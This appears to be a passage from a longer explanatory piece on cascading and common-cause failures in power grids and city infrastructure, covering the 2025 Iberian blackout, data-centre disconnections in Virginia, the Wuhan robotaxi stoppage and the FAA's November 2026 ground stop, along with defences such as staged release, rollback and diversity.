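On 28 April 2025, at 12:33 p.m., mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. More than 50 million people were without electricity, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. The blackout disrupted trains, traffic signals and telecommunications. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from operators and regulators, led by specialists from Austria and Hungary, which the blackout had not affected. The panel published its final report on 20 March 2026.

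The failure involved voltage, which depends on reactive power, the power that flows back and forth in an alternating-current network without doing useful work. Equipment raises the voltage by supplying reactive power and lowers it by absorbing reactive power. Long, lightly loaded lines also supply reactive power, so voltage tends to rise when less power flows through them.

On a clear, still day, solar power was supplying around 60 per cent of Spain's electricity. Shortly after noon, the grid began to oscillate at 0.63 hertz, or once every 1.6 seconds. The panel traced this to converters in one area of southern Spain. Converters are the electronic devices that connect solar plants and similar equipment to the grid. A second oscillation, at 0.2 hertz, was a known pattern in which whole regions of the European grid swing against each other.

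Spanish and French operators damped both oscillations by cutting Spain's power exports and reconnecting lines inside the country. Both measures reduced the load on individual lines, which raised the voltage. At 12:32 it was still below 420 kilovolts, on a network with a nominal voltage of 400 kilovolts.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | First oscillation |
| 12:19–12:22 | Second oscillation |
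| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW and voltage rises |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, cutting off 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
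| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnects |

The three groups of disconnections removed 2,010 MW in about 21 seconds. Each plant that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so its loss raised the voltage and caused the next plants to disconnect. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* gives the voltage at the first Badajoz disconnection as 435.4 kilovolts, but adds that the loss of generation may already have affected the reading. The gruizlegal blog post *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026) reproduces a section of the final report stating that voltage was more than 10 per cent too high for only 16 seconds. The European incident classification scale counts high voltage only after it has lasted 30 seconds.

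Automatic load shedding, the last line of defence, worked as designed but did not help. It disconnects customers when frequency falls, which is the right response to a shortage of generation. The original problem here was high voltage, which shedding load can make worse, according to EPRI. The panel's simulations also showed that more inertia, the steadying effect of heavy rotating generators, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of Europe. More capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

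### What the panel found

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes a combination of causes and no single root cause. Several involved controllers whose response made sense for one plant but was bad for the grid.

Spain's rules required renewable plants to absorb reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output. A plant that absorbed 20 units of reactive power while producing 100 MW would absorb only 10 at 50 MW, however high the voltage was. The plants that reduced output at 12:32 therefore absorbed less reactive power, which raised the voltage when it needed to be lowered.

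Many conventional power stations were supposed to support the voltage, but some absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. The rules did not specify how quickly the stations should respond, nor did they penalise stations that fell short.

Operators manually connected shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. They had disconnected some of the reactors minutes earlier, when the oscillations briefly lowered the voltage. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was in use, and there was no time to connect the rest.

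Spain also let its 400-kilovolt network reach 435 kilovolts on occasion, while Portugal's limit was 420. Some Spanish plants were required to stay connected only up to 435, so they could disconnect at a voltage the rules permitted. Other plants had protection set to trip below the required voltage, or to trip instantly when a short delay would have let a spike pass. Rooftop solar panels, which operators could neither monitor nor control, disconnected as well.

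Experts disagree about how much the oscillations contributed to the blackout. Karin Kritzinger of the think tank Agora Energiewende sees a feedback loop between electronic devices as central to it. *Modern system, modern rules* (Kritzinger, 2026) explains that such a loop can occur without any device malfunctioning, and that the panel could not fully establish which devices had interacted. According to Power Magazine's account of the final report, the oscillations shaped the conditions but did not directly cause the collapse. The timeline supports the second view, since the oscillations had died down by 12:32. The delayed corrections in the earlier calculation are a fair model of the oscillations but not of the final cascade, in which each disconnection pushed the voltage further in the same direction.

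ENTSO-E does not list a learned controller among the causes of the blackout. Renewable plants used a fixed ratio, protection devices used fixed thresholds, and people switched the reactors. The blackout is good evidence that simple automatic responses can together destabilise a grid, but it is not evidence about how well AI would run one. Spain had too little automation in one respect, and the panel recommends switching the reactors automatically. Each automatic reactor will add another controller acting on a shared voltage, so engineers will have to coordinate these too.

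### The dispute over responsibility

Spain's grid operator and its power companies have blamed each other since the first weeks after the April 2025 blackout. The operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), concluded that some plants had disconnected incorrectly and others had broken the rules on voltage control. Orain's *Red Electric blames the power stations for the April blackout* (2025) reports that Beatriz Corredor, president of the operator's parent company, argued that the blackout would not have happened if the power stations had met their commitments.

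Aelec, an industry group that includes Iberdrola and Endesa, replied that controlling voltage was the operator's job. According to Spain in English (2025), it claimed that its members had met or exceeded their obligations and that Red Eléctrica had enough plants available but chose not to use them. In Ara's *Endesa and Iberdrola again point the finger at Red Eléctrica*, an Iberdrola executive rejects the idea of many causes and gives only one, an error in planning the voltage control.

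The government's June 2025 report described some disconnections as "apparently improper", according to Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*, and also questioned the operator's planning. The state owns 20 per cent of the operator, so it had some interest in a milder finding about the operator.

EPRI's review gives the companies' case some technical support. EPRI reports that the number of scheduled generators able to control voltage was the lowest of 2025, and that one had dropped out the night before and was not replaced. It also counted more than 100 manual switching actions that morning. However, Iberdrola and Endesa paid for the review, and EPRI based it on reports published before the panel's final one. EPRI declines to assign blame.

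The two accounts are more compatible than the parties suggest. Spain lacked the capacity to absorb enough reactive power quickly. It would have had more if the operator had scheduled more plants, or if the plants already running had followed the rules. The panel found shortcomings on both sides and left national authorities to decide liability.

In April 2026, Spain's competition and energy regulator, CNMC, opened 20 penalty cases against companies including Red Eléctrica, Iberdrola, Endesa and Naturgy, according to Nació Digital's *La CNMC obre 20 expedients sancionadors a diverses empreses*. Infobae's *La CNMC abre expedientes sancionadores por posibles infracciones durante el apagón* (2026) reports CNMC's statement that the cases did not by themselves attribute the cause of the blackout to anyone. By 3 December 2026, CNMC had calculated the first penalties, for minor infringements, according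 to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026). The penalties may establish who broke which rule, but they won't show whether full compliance would have prevented the blackout.

### South Australia, 2016

Protection settings helped to black out the whole state of South Australia on 28 September 2016. A storm with tornadoes brought down transmission lines and caused six dips in voltage within about two minutes. Wind turbines normally stay connected through a short dip, but those at nine wind farms had a protective setting that limited how many dips they would stay connected through in a given period. When the number of dips exceeded that limit, the farms cut their output by 456 MW in less than seven seconds.

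The main power line from the neighbouring state of Victoria took up the shortfall, became overloaded and disconnected. About 850,000 customers lost power. The setting that shut down the wind turbines after repeated voltage dips protected them from stress and worked as their manufacturers intended. The Australian Energy Market Operator, which ran the grid, did not know about the setting, so its computer models predicted that the wind farms would keep running. The controls were conventional and did not use machine learning. The farms' owners later changed the settings so that the turbines could keep running through more dips.

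### Virginia, 2024 and 2026

Eight years later, a similar count disconnected data centres in Virginia. *Incident Review*, a report by NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes the event. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a device that protects a 230-kilovolt line from lightning failed and caused a permanent fault. Most line faults are brief, so automatic equipment disconnects the line and then tries to reconnect it. This line's equipment tried three times from each end, causing six short circuits in 82 seconds, each lasting 42 to 66 milliseconds.

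Each fault cut the local voltage to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal. Data centres have batteries or flywheels that take over during such dips, and many return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. Some also count the dips and, typically after three in one minute, switch to backup power until somebody reconnects them by hand. The NERC presentation *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts* (Bauer, 2025) calls this "3 strikes you're out".

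The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand disappeared at once. In total, data centres dropped about 1,500 MW of demand, most of which did not return for hours. With less demand, frequency rose slightly, to 60.047 hertz, and voltage rose to 7 per cent above normal before operators switched off equipment that was raising it.

The grid's protection had cleared every fault correctly, and the data centres had protected their computers. If the pairs of reconnection attempts had been more than a minute apart, the data centres' count would never have passed two, but the line would have stayed out longer after an ordinary lightning strike. NERC recommends that grid engineers account for such disconnections when setting reconnection times. The data centres may have been running AI, but their backup controls used a simple count, and NERC mentions no learned controller.

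A larger repeat followed on 22 July 2026. The cause appears to have been badly tightened bolts, which overheated a joint until a conductor pulled free. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a presentation for the regional grid operator PJM, puts the total loss at about 3,800 MW. The local utility's preliminary timeline, published with it, shows a first loss of 2,970 MW and a second of 1,099 MW a little over a minute later. The first loss raised the voltage, which disconnected more data centres. This made the event a small cascade, a sequence in which one failure causes another. It stopped after automatic equipment and operators lowered the voltage, and customers returned to the grid within 30 minutes.

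PJM reports that Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its Operating Committee, thinks the data centres disconnect too early. An outage harms a single data centre far more than losing that customer harms the grid, but this is not true when several thousand megawatts of demand disconnect together. NERC is due to file its first standards for such sites by the end of 2026. These will require data about how the sites behave, but Wharton does not expect a rule on how much disturbance they must ride through until 2027.

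### Cascades and the single-loss rule

The most familiar kind of cascade is an overload. Suppose three identical lines, each able to carry 100 MW, supply a city that uses 240 MW, so each carries 80 MW. If one fails, the other two must carry 120 MW each. Their protection disconnects them to prevent overheating, and the city loses power. In the North American blackout of 2003, the loss of a few lines spread in much this way.

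To prevent this, operators plan for the loss of any single element, such as a line, transformer or generator. Engineers call this the N−1 rule, because the grid must still work with one of its N elements missing. In the example, the rule limits the city to 200 MW, or about 67 MW on each line, so that if one line failed, the other two would carry 100 MW each. A third of the capacity goes unused on an ordinary day. After a loss, operators must rearrange the grid so that it can survive another.

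Digital Substation reports that Spain's grid met this rule in all the operators' coordination calculations on the morning of the blackout. But the rule only covers the elements that operators list. For planning purposes, a thousand devices that will disconnect at the same voltage are a single element, and often a very large one. Operators had planned for the loss of big power stations, but NERC notes that they had not planned for a simultaneous loss of demand on the scale seen in Virginia. Operators need to know the settings of such a group of devices before they can include it in the calculation.

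### Learned controllers on simulated grids

Researchers have tested learned controllers mostly against overloads. Since 2019 the French grid operator RTE has run competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which a program manages a simulated grid. Every five minutes of simulated time, the program may switch connections inside a substation or change how much generators produce. If a line stays overloaded for too long, the simulator disconnects it, and the run ends when the grid can no longer supply its customers. Programs score higher by avoiding blackouts at low cost.

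The 2020 contest at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, attracted more than 300 participants. One track tested robustness against an opponent that disconnected power lines without warning, and another tested whether a program could adapt to different amounts of renewable energy. A team from the Chinese company Baidu won both. *Action Set Based Policy Optimization for Safe Power Grid Management* (Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team's learned program proposed only a shortlist of actions. A second program then tried each action in the simulator and rejected any that would break the grid's limits, so much of the safety came from this conventional check.

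Later work has been less optimistic. Marchesini and colleagues worked with grid operators to develop *RL2Grid* (2025), a set of standard tests, and ran well-known reinforcement-learning methods on it. They concluded that real grids would need new methods, because existing ones struggled with complicated grid behaviour, long planning horizons and strict physical limits.

These tests are weak evidence about the failures in Spain or Virginia. The simulator calculates a settled state of the grid at five-minute intervals, so it cannot show a swing that takes 1.6 seconds. Spain's cascade took only 27 seconds from the first large disconnection to the last link. In the contests, one program also controlled the whole grid, so they did not test whether several learned controllers would destabilise one another. A better test would put, for example, three separately trained controllers on one grid, with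 realistic delays, and compare the resulting swings with those under a single controller.

### Coordinated settings

The simplest fix for the three controllers with K = 0.4 is to divide a fixed total K among them. A total of 0.25 gives the fastest correction without overshoot, so each controller should use about 0.08. Somebody has to know how many controllers there are and reduce the settings when another is added, which is manageable for a dozen power stations but difficult for a million chargers that people buy in shops.

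Protection settings need the same attention. Solar installations in Germany once had to disconnect when the grid frequency reached 50.2 hertz. This was harmless while there were few of them, but by about 2011 several thousand megawatts could disconnect at once. Germany then required its distribution grid operators to have the settings of larger installations changed, at considerable expense. The panel on the Iberian blackout recommends that grid operators check generators' settings and investigate every unexpected disconnection, including those on ordinary days, when a wrong setting can be discovered with little harm.

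### Randomised delays

Devices that react to the same price can each wait a random time before responding. Suppose that, in the district with 2,000 cars, a random tenth of the idle chargers start in each interval when the price is low, and a random tenth of the active ones stop in each interval when it is high. Demand then climbs for about six intervals and afterwards stays between roughly 9.4 and 10.8 MW, instead of swinging between 4 and 18 MW. The random choice has the same effect as a smaller K. The supplier would still need to raise the price earlier, at perhaps 9 MW, to keep demand within the 10 MW limit.

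Since 2022, Britain has required new home chargers to include a random delay of up to ten minutes, which drivers can override. The delay smooths the sudden jump in demand when a cheap tariff begins, but does little to reduce the peak. If 2,000 cars each need two hours of charging, all of them are charging within ten minutes and together draw 14 MW. Spreading the starts over six hours would cut the peak to about 4.7 MW. Drivers who need their cars early would have to be able to opt out, and the scheme would work only if most drivers stayed in it.

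### Damping and limits on the rate of change

Damping means opposing the movement of a swing as well as its size. If the three controllers together also subtract 0.4 times the latest change in x, and can measure that change without delay, the system becomes stable at their combined K of 1.2, and the swings shrink by about 11 per cent a step. If the change is also measured one step late, no amount of this correction makes the system stable. Good damping therefore depends on fast local measurements. Power system stabilisers, fitted to large generators, work this way. The panel found that some large generators in the region had none, and that others damped the swings too weakly.

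Engineers can also limit how fast each device changes its output. The panel recommends smoothing rapid output changes at power plants, because some plants had changed output so quickly that the effect on voltage resembled switching equipment on or off. NERC wants limits on how fast data centres return to the grid, because 1,500 MW of load returning at once would itself disturb the grid.

A rate limit reduces the size of the swings but does not stop them. If the three delayed controllers together can change output by at most 30 MW per step, the swing settles at 30 MW in each direction after about 15 steps and continues indefinitely, instead of growing to hundreds of megawatts. The limit also slows the response to a real emergency. The first 100 MW surplus clears at step 5, compared with step 2 without the limit.

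## One fault that stops many devices at once

Devices can also fail together without affecting one another, if they all depend on the same thing. Engineers call this common-cause failure. Installing two of everything, the most familiar way to make a system reliable, gives less protection when both depend on the same thing. At Merrimack Valley, the backup regulators relied on the same pipe as the main ones. City devices often share much more. Thousands of lamps, signals or taxis may run the same program, read the same database, take the time from the same satellites, and rely on one network and one supplier.

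### The beta-factor model

Suppose a road tunnel has two smoke-detection channels, each a complete set of equipment from sensor to alarm. Each fails once in every 1,000 times the alarm is needed. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in every million times (0.001 × 0.001).

The beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming developed for nuclear plants in the 1970s, drops the assumption of independence. It splits each channel's failures into a fraction, β, that disables both channels at once, and a remainder that affects only one. If p is the chance that one channel fails:

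probability that both fail = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.001 and β = 5 per cent, shared faults cause both channels to fail 50 times in a million demands, and independent faults cause both to fail 0.9 times. The two channels therefore fail together about 51 times in a million demands, compared with once if all their failures were independent.

| Design | Complete failures per million demands |
|---|---|
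| Two channels, nothing shared | 1 |
| Two channels, 5% of failures shared | 51 |
| Three channels, 5% of failures shared by all three | 50 |
| Two channels, 1% of failures shared | 11 |
| Two channels, each ten times as reliable, 5% shared | 5 |

A third channel adds almost no protection here, because whatever disables the first two also disables the third. The designers would do better to spend the money on separating the two channels they have or making each one more reliable.

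The model's weak point is β, which is hard to estimate from failure records because shared failures are rare. If β is 5 per cent, a city that has recorded 20 failures should expect one to be shared, and there is a 36 per cent chance that none is. Engineers therefore usually estimate β from a checklist, with questions such as whether the channels share a cabinet, a power supply or a maintenance crew. The international safety standard IEC 61508 gives typical values of about 0.5 to 10 per cent, but these are for random hardware faults.

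For a software fault, β can be 100 per cent, because two copies of one program, given the same input in the same state, make the same mistake. This is also true of learned controllers. In a fleet of taxis, the cars are on different streets and receive different input, so a flaw in the shared driving software may show up in one car at a time until something puts the whole fleet in the same situation.

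### Wuhan, 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. The police received their first reports at 8:57 p.m. and said that nobody was injured, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). In a video cited by Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), a traffic officer said that at least 100 taxis had stopped. Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step out into heavy traffic and phoned the police. Local media reported that some people spent nearly two hours inside.

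The stopped taxis almost certainly had a common cause. If 1,000 taxis each independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stalled at any given moment, one would be stalled on average, and the probability of finding 100 stalled together would be below 1 in 10^150.

The cause is much less clear. The police attributed the outage to a "system failure" and were still investigating, and Baidu had not responded when Reuters published its report on 1 April. A failed server that every car must reach, a faulty software update, a damaged map or an expired security certificate could each have stopped the cars, but all of these are conjecture. Wuhan is one of the few cases of its kind because a learned system was driving the cars, but the learned part may not have failed. Each car may have entered the safe state its designers chose by stopping, although a stationary car in a fast lane is a hazard and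 a hundred calls for help at once can overwhelm the staff.

A few weeks later, China suspended new permits for autonomous driving nationwide. Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, reported in May, citing Bloomberg, that companies could not add cars to their fleets, start new tests or expand to more cities. The suspension was blunt, since it also covered companies whose cars had kept running. But it made some sense while the cause was unknown, because the same fault could stop any car added to a fleet.

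### New York, 2019

Devices can also share a clock. GPS satellites broadcast the date as a week number, which the original signal stores in ten binary digits. The number therefore returns to 0 after reaching 1,023, which happens every 1,024 weeks, or about 19.6 years. It returned to 0 on the night of 6 April 2019, and receivers whose software did not allow for this calculated the date as 22 August 1999.

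New York City's municipal wireless network failed that night and stayed down for more than a week. The police had used it to collect data from licence-plate readers, and the transport department had used it to adjust traffic signals remotely. The signals kept working because each signal controller stores its timings in its own cabinet. The network was conventional equipment and involved no machine learning.

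More base stations of the same model would not have helped, since all of them would have misread the date at the same moment. Ordinary testing would have missed the fault because the equipment worked correctly until that night. To find it, engineers would have had to feed the equipment a simulated satellite signal with a later date. They had good reason to do so, as the rollover date had been predictable for decades and the US government had published a reminder the year before. The next rollover is due in November 2038. Newer GPS signals use 13 binary digits to count weeks, enough for 157 years, but old receivers cannot read these signals.

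### Westminster, 2018–2019

Street lamps in Westminster, central London, burned day and night for about three months because a supplier ran out of money. Harvard Technology, which controlled the lamps through a wireless system called LeafNut, entered insolvency protection in December 2018. The company or its administrators then appear to have locked the council out of the controls, according to Buildings' *Snag leaves London street lights on during the day for three months* (2019). The fault affected between 8,000 and 14,000 lamps, up to half of those in the district.

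No lamp was broken, and the controls were conventional. The council said it had been preparing for the problem for months, but normal service returned only in March 2019, after the council paid Harvard's administrators an undisclosed fee. Another lighting company, Lucy Zodion, had bought some of Harvard's assets in February and helped restore the system.

This wasted electricity but was not a safety breach. If 10,000 lamps each drew 100 watts for 12 unnecessary hours a day, they would waste about 1.1 million kilowatt-hours in 90 days. If the lamps had stayed off when they lost their instructions, half the district could have been dark through the longest nights of the year. The council's opponents reasonably asked why the repair had taken so long. A contract that gave the council its own copy of the software and passwords would probably have shortened the outage, because the obstacle was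 more legal and financial than technical.

### A backup that read the same file

US air traffic control has had two well-documented failures of this kind on a national scale, both in conventional equipment. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sends pilots notices about hazards such as closed runways and flocks of birds. On the night of 10 January 2023, the computer system that distributes these notices began to fail, and technicians switched to its backup. A person familiar with the FAA's review told a news agency that the backup tried to read the same damaged data and also failed (Wenatchee World). Technicians had to shut down the whole system to restore it, and the FAA stopped departures nationwide for about 90 minutes the next morning.

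The FAA later concluded that contract workers had deleted files by mistake while synchronising the main database with the backup. Synchronisation keeps the backup up to date, so it protects against a broken disk, but it also copies a wrong entry or a deletion to the backup within seconds. A third copy, deliberately kept a day old, would have survived, but staff would have had to re-enter a day's notices by hand.

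### The router flood of 13 November 2026

The second failure was much larger. At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November 2026, radio and radar links became unstable at 17 of the FAA's 22 en-route centres, which direct aircraft at high altitude. The FAA halted departures nationwide, and traffic did not resume until 8:15 p.m. It was the longest nationwide ground stop since September 2001. More than 18,000 flights were cancelled over three days, according to *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* in The Straits Times.

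The outage was partial. MeriTalk reports that some radio frequencies and radar feeds remained available, and that life-saving and law enforcement flights continued. WSVN's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* reports that controllers had trouble with their backup lines as well as their primary ones because the same flood of messages affected both. Aircraft that had not left could safely stay on the ground, but those already in the air still had to land with unreliable communications.

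Newly installed devices at two remote sites, a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas, and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, sent about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which overwhelmed older routers elsewhere in the network. The devices translate between the FAA's older equipment and newer digital lines. The network stabilised once L3Harris, the contractor that owns and runs it, blocked both sites.

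The parties disagree about what started the flood, though nobody seriously disputes that it happened. The most detailed account is the FAA's preliminary finding, which its administrator, Bryan Bedford, gave to a House subcommittee on 1 December. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports that an L3Harris technician tried and failed to install the El Dorado device on 21 October. He returned on 13 November and struggled again, because the main fibre-optic line had a fault he didn't know about. He eventually forced the installation through, and the device flooded the network over a backup copper line.

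L3Harris (2026) instead blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre, and asked the manufacturer, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, to modify its software. Hewlett Packard Enterprise sees no defect to repair. Its chief executive said the device was not strictly a router, had worked as L3Harris configured it, and had multicast, a feature that sends one message to many recipients, switched on when it did not need it, according to AVweb's *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage*. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy largely took the manufacturer's side on 2 December, telling senators that a misconfigured router had caused a "loop of data" (Associated Press, *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed*, 2026).

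Spare connections can create loops in a network, and a loop can turn a few messages into a flood. Suppose four routers are all connected to one another, so that the network survives the loss of any link. Each router forwards a broadcast message to every neighbour except the one it came from. The first router sends three copies, the routers that receive them send six, and the number keeps doubling, reaching 1,536 at the tenth step. Networks normally prevent this by keeping spare links switched off until they are needed, or by discarding a message after a set number of hops. The public accounts are too vague to show whether the FAA's network failed in exactly this way.

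The four explanations could fit together. A faulty line could have made the device keep trying to connect, the multicast setting could have sent every attempt to many recipients, and older routers of a different type could have failed to cope. This reconstruction is not an official finding. L3Harris's logs might show whether it is right, but Duffy said the company had refused to hand them over, and Bedford said the FAA had been unable to interview the technician.

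AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell asked why this installation caused trouble when 68 earlier ones had not. Those 68 successes are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If each installation had a 1 per cent chance of causing a flood, 68 in a row would succeed about half the time, and the more than 3,600 installations the FAA plans would cause about 36 floods.

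In 2009, a misconfigured router had already disrupted the same kind of network and delayed 820 flights. Hanson (2026) notes in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that the government's inspector general traced the fault to a technician from Harris, which later became part of L3Harris. The FAA then introduced safeguards for network changes. Bedford told Congress he did not think they had been effective, according to WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*.

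### The suspicion about SMART

Many people first suspected artificial intelligence. The FAA had extended its planning tool SMART to all 22 en-route centres on 10 November, three days before the ground stop. SMART combines about 200 data streams, such as weather, flight paths and staffing, to suggest routes around congestion. On the day of the failure, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said officials were looking into a possible link, according to AviationPros' *FAA Issues Nationwide Ground Stop*.

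WKNO's *FAA lifts the nationwide ground stop for all U.S. airports* (2026) reports that the developer, Air Space Intelligence, denied any connection the same day. Boston 25 News reports that the FAA also rejected the theory. Both had an interest in denying it, but stronger evidence supports them. Blocking two sites unrelated to SMART stabilised the network. L3Harris and Hewlett Packard Enterprise also looked for the cause in the network equipment, even though they would have gained from blaming someone else's software.

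SMART only advises. Delta Air Lines said that facilities around Atlanta accepted 50 of SMART's 58 suggestions on 4 November, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (2026). It is mildly encouraging that they did not accept the other eight, but this doesn't show whether controllers would spot a dangerously wrong suggestion.

The questions people asked about SMART before the ground stop remain reasonable. NewsChannel 5's *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* reports that House Democrats requested a safety audit in October, partly because they were concerned that SMART might invent safety-critical information. The controllers' union says it took no part in the design or testing. With a single tool advising every centre, one bad forecast could also produce bad advice across the country at once. This is an inference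 from the design, and no such event is on record.

### Staged release

In a staged release, engineers install a change on a few devices, wait, and continue only if those devices work normally. For 1,000 signal controllers, they might update ten on the first day, another 90 on the second and the rest on the third. A fault that immediately stops every updated controller would then stop ten instead of 1,000.

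On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file of detection rules to customers around the world at once, instead of in stages. The file crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at airlines, hospitals and emergency call centres. It was not a learned model. CrowdStrike has since released such files in stages.

Staging is less effective at catching intermittent faults. The first two stages provide 110 device-days of testing. If a fault has a 1 per cent chance per day of stopping a device, there is a one in three chance that no device fails during those stages. The fault would then reach the whole city and stop about ten junctions a day, which the city could probably manage while engineers found the cause.

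Faults that depend on a shared trigger are more dangerous, because they can pass every stage of a release and then affect every device at once. New York's equipment had worked for years before the satellite date changed. The device in Amarillo had been in place for about three weeks before the work in El Dorado apparently triggered the fault. For a learned controller, the trigger might be the first snow of the winter, which a three-day release in June would not test.

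The first stage should therefore include awkward sites, such as those with the oldest cabinets or the worst lines, as well as convenient ones. Engineers should also decide in advance when to stop. A technician on a second trip to a remote site is under some pressure to finish the job. With a rule against activating any device that cannot configure itself, he would not have to decide whether to activate it.

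### Rollback

Rollback, which means returning to the last version that worked, is quick only if the device can still receive instructions. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, but computers that had already crashed often could not download the correction, so staff had to repair many of them by hand.

A safer design keeps both the old and new software on the device. After an update, the device starts the new version, and a separate watchdog waits for confirmation that it works. If none arrives within, say, five minutes, the watchdog restarts the old version without needing the network. The device should send the confirmation only after testing that it can do its actual job. Otherwise, a street lamp that no longer responds to its sensor could still confirm the update and keep the bad version.

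Learned controllers need more care to restore. Restoring an old model is of little use if the update also changed the program that prepares measurements for it, because the old model would receive data in a form that was not in its training data. Engineers have to store the model, that program and the settings together. If the controller retrains itself every night, they also have to keep dated copies, or there may be no earlier version to return to.

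Isolating faulty devices is often faster than rollback. The FAA's network recovered when L3Harris blocked two sites, before anyone knew why the devices there had malfunctioned. The FAA then disabled broadcasting on about 60 similar devices as a precaution. Finding the source was slow, and both the FAA and L3Harris now promise better monitoring.

### Diversity

Another defence is to use devices that do not share faults. Suppose a city buys all its signal controllers from one supplier, and each year there is a 10 per cent chance that a fault stops them all. If the city instead buys half from each of two suppliers, each with that same 10 per cent risk but with unrelated faults, the chance of losing all the signals falls to 1 per cent, but the chance of losing half rises from zero to 18 per cent. The average number of signals lost stays the same. The city gains only if losing all the signals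 is more than twice as bad as losing half, which it probably is, because police officers can direct traffic at some junctions but not at every one.

Devices from different suppliers can still have the same fault. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986 by having 27 programmers at two universities write the same program independently. They ran every version on a million test cases, and two or more versions failed on more than a thousand of them, far more than if the errors had been independent. Different programmers had made mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem.

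Learned controllers trained on similar data may share a weakness. Suppose two vision models each miss 1 per cent of pedestrians and half of those misses are shared. Both models then miss the same pedestrians about 0.5 per cent of the time, compared with 0.01 per cent if their misses were independent. Adding a radar would probably help more than adding a second vision model.

Using different types of device can also cause failures. If L3Harris is right, the flood began because two types of router were incompatible, and a network with only one type might have avoided it. Different devices give the most protection when they work on separate paths, so that either can do the job alone. When every message has to pass through both, the system depends on both devices and the connection between them.

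### Local operation without the network

When devices can work alone, many network failures cause only a minor loss of service. New York's traffic signals could run on stored timings, and a street lamp needs only a light sensor or a clock. A driverless taxi needs far more, because it has to find a safe place to stop without help from a distant server.

Even a simple device works less well the longer it is cut off from the network. An inexpensive quartz clock may drift by 20 parts in a million, or 1.7 seconds a day. After a week it can be wrong by 12 seconds, and two neighbouring junctions can differ by 24 seconds if their clocks drift in opposite directions. Each junction would still be safe, but drivers leaving one green light would often arrive at a red one. A street lamp whose clock drifted at this rate for three months would switch on less than three minutes early or late, which hardly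 matters.

Local operation also has to start automatically, and engineers have to practise it. The simplest test is to disconnect a few devices on an ordinary day and leave them offline for a week. This would reveal a lamp that waits indefinitely for a server, or a signal controller with stored timings from before the road was rebuilt.

### The pressure to patch quickly

Staged release takes time, and security specialists increasingly want updates installed at once. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations describes the reason in *The Real Reason Why Everything Seems to Be Crashing*. He writes that researchers using AI tools had found major bugs in PHP and Java, software that thousands of businesses and governments use. Once a flaw is known, attackers can exploit every device that has not received the fix.

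Whether to release a security update in stages depends on the risk that the update fails and the risk of an attack before every device is patched. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an update has a 2 per cent chance of stopping a city's whole fleet of devices if engineers release it at once, but only 0.5 per cent if they release it in stages over ten days. Suppose also that an attack and a failed update would do equal harm. If the chance of an attack through the unpatched flaw is 0.1 per cent a day, a staged release adds about 1 percentage point of attack risk but removes 1.5 points of failure risk, so it is safer. If AI tools raise the chance of an attack to 0.5 per cent a day, a staged release adds nearly 5 points of attack risk, and releasing the update at once is safer. This calculation slightly overstates the attack risk of a staged release, because the first devices are protected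 from the first day.

A shorter staged release is often better than no staging, provided that it leaves enough time to catch most of the faults. If the stages take two days in total, the higher rate of attack adds only 1 per cent. Automated tests on a simulator can catch some faults beforehand. Engineers can also keep security corrections separate from new features, since a small change is easier to test and to reverse.

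The link some people have drawn between this pressure and the outages of November 2026 is conjecture. Microsoft, Apple, several banks and an internal network of the National Security Agency also had failures within about a week of the ground stop, and Senator Mark Warner suggested that the events were a consequence of how fast AI is changing cybersecurity. Segal writes that all the available public evidence suggests the events were unconnected. The theory fits the FAA's failure particularly badly, because L3Harris was replacing an old copper line that was due to be discontinued, not rushing out a security patch.

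Cities can also gain time to correct the flaw, for example by switching off the vulnerable function or blocking outside access to it. If a city's traffic signals can run for a week on stored timings, it can even disconnect them while it tests the patch. Its engineers could not then see broken signals from the control room, so they would have to send people out to look.

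## Handing control back to people

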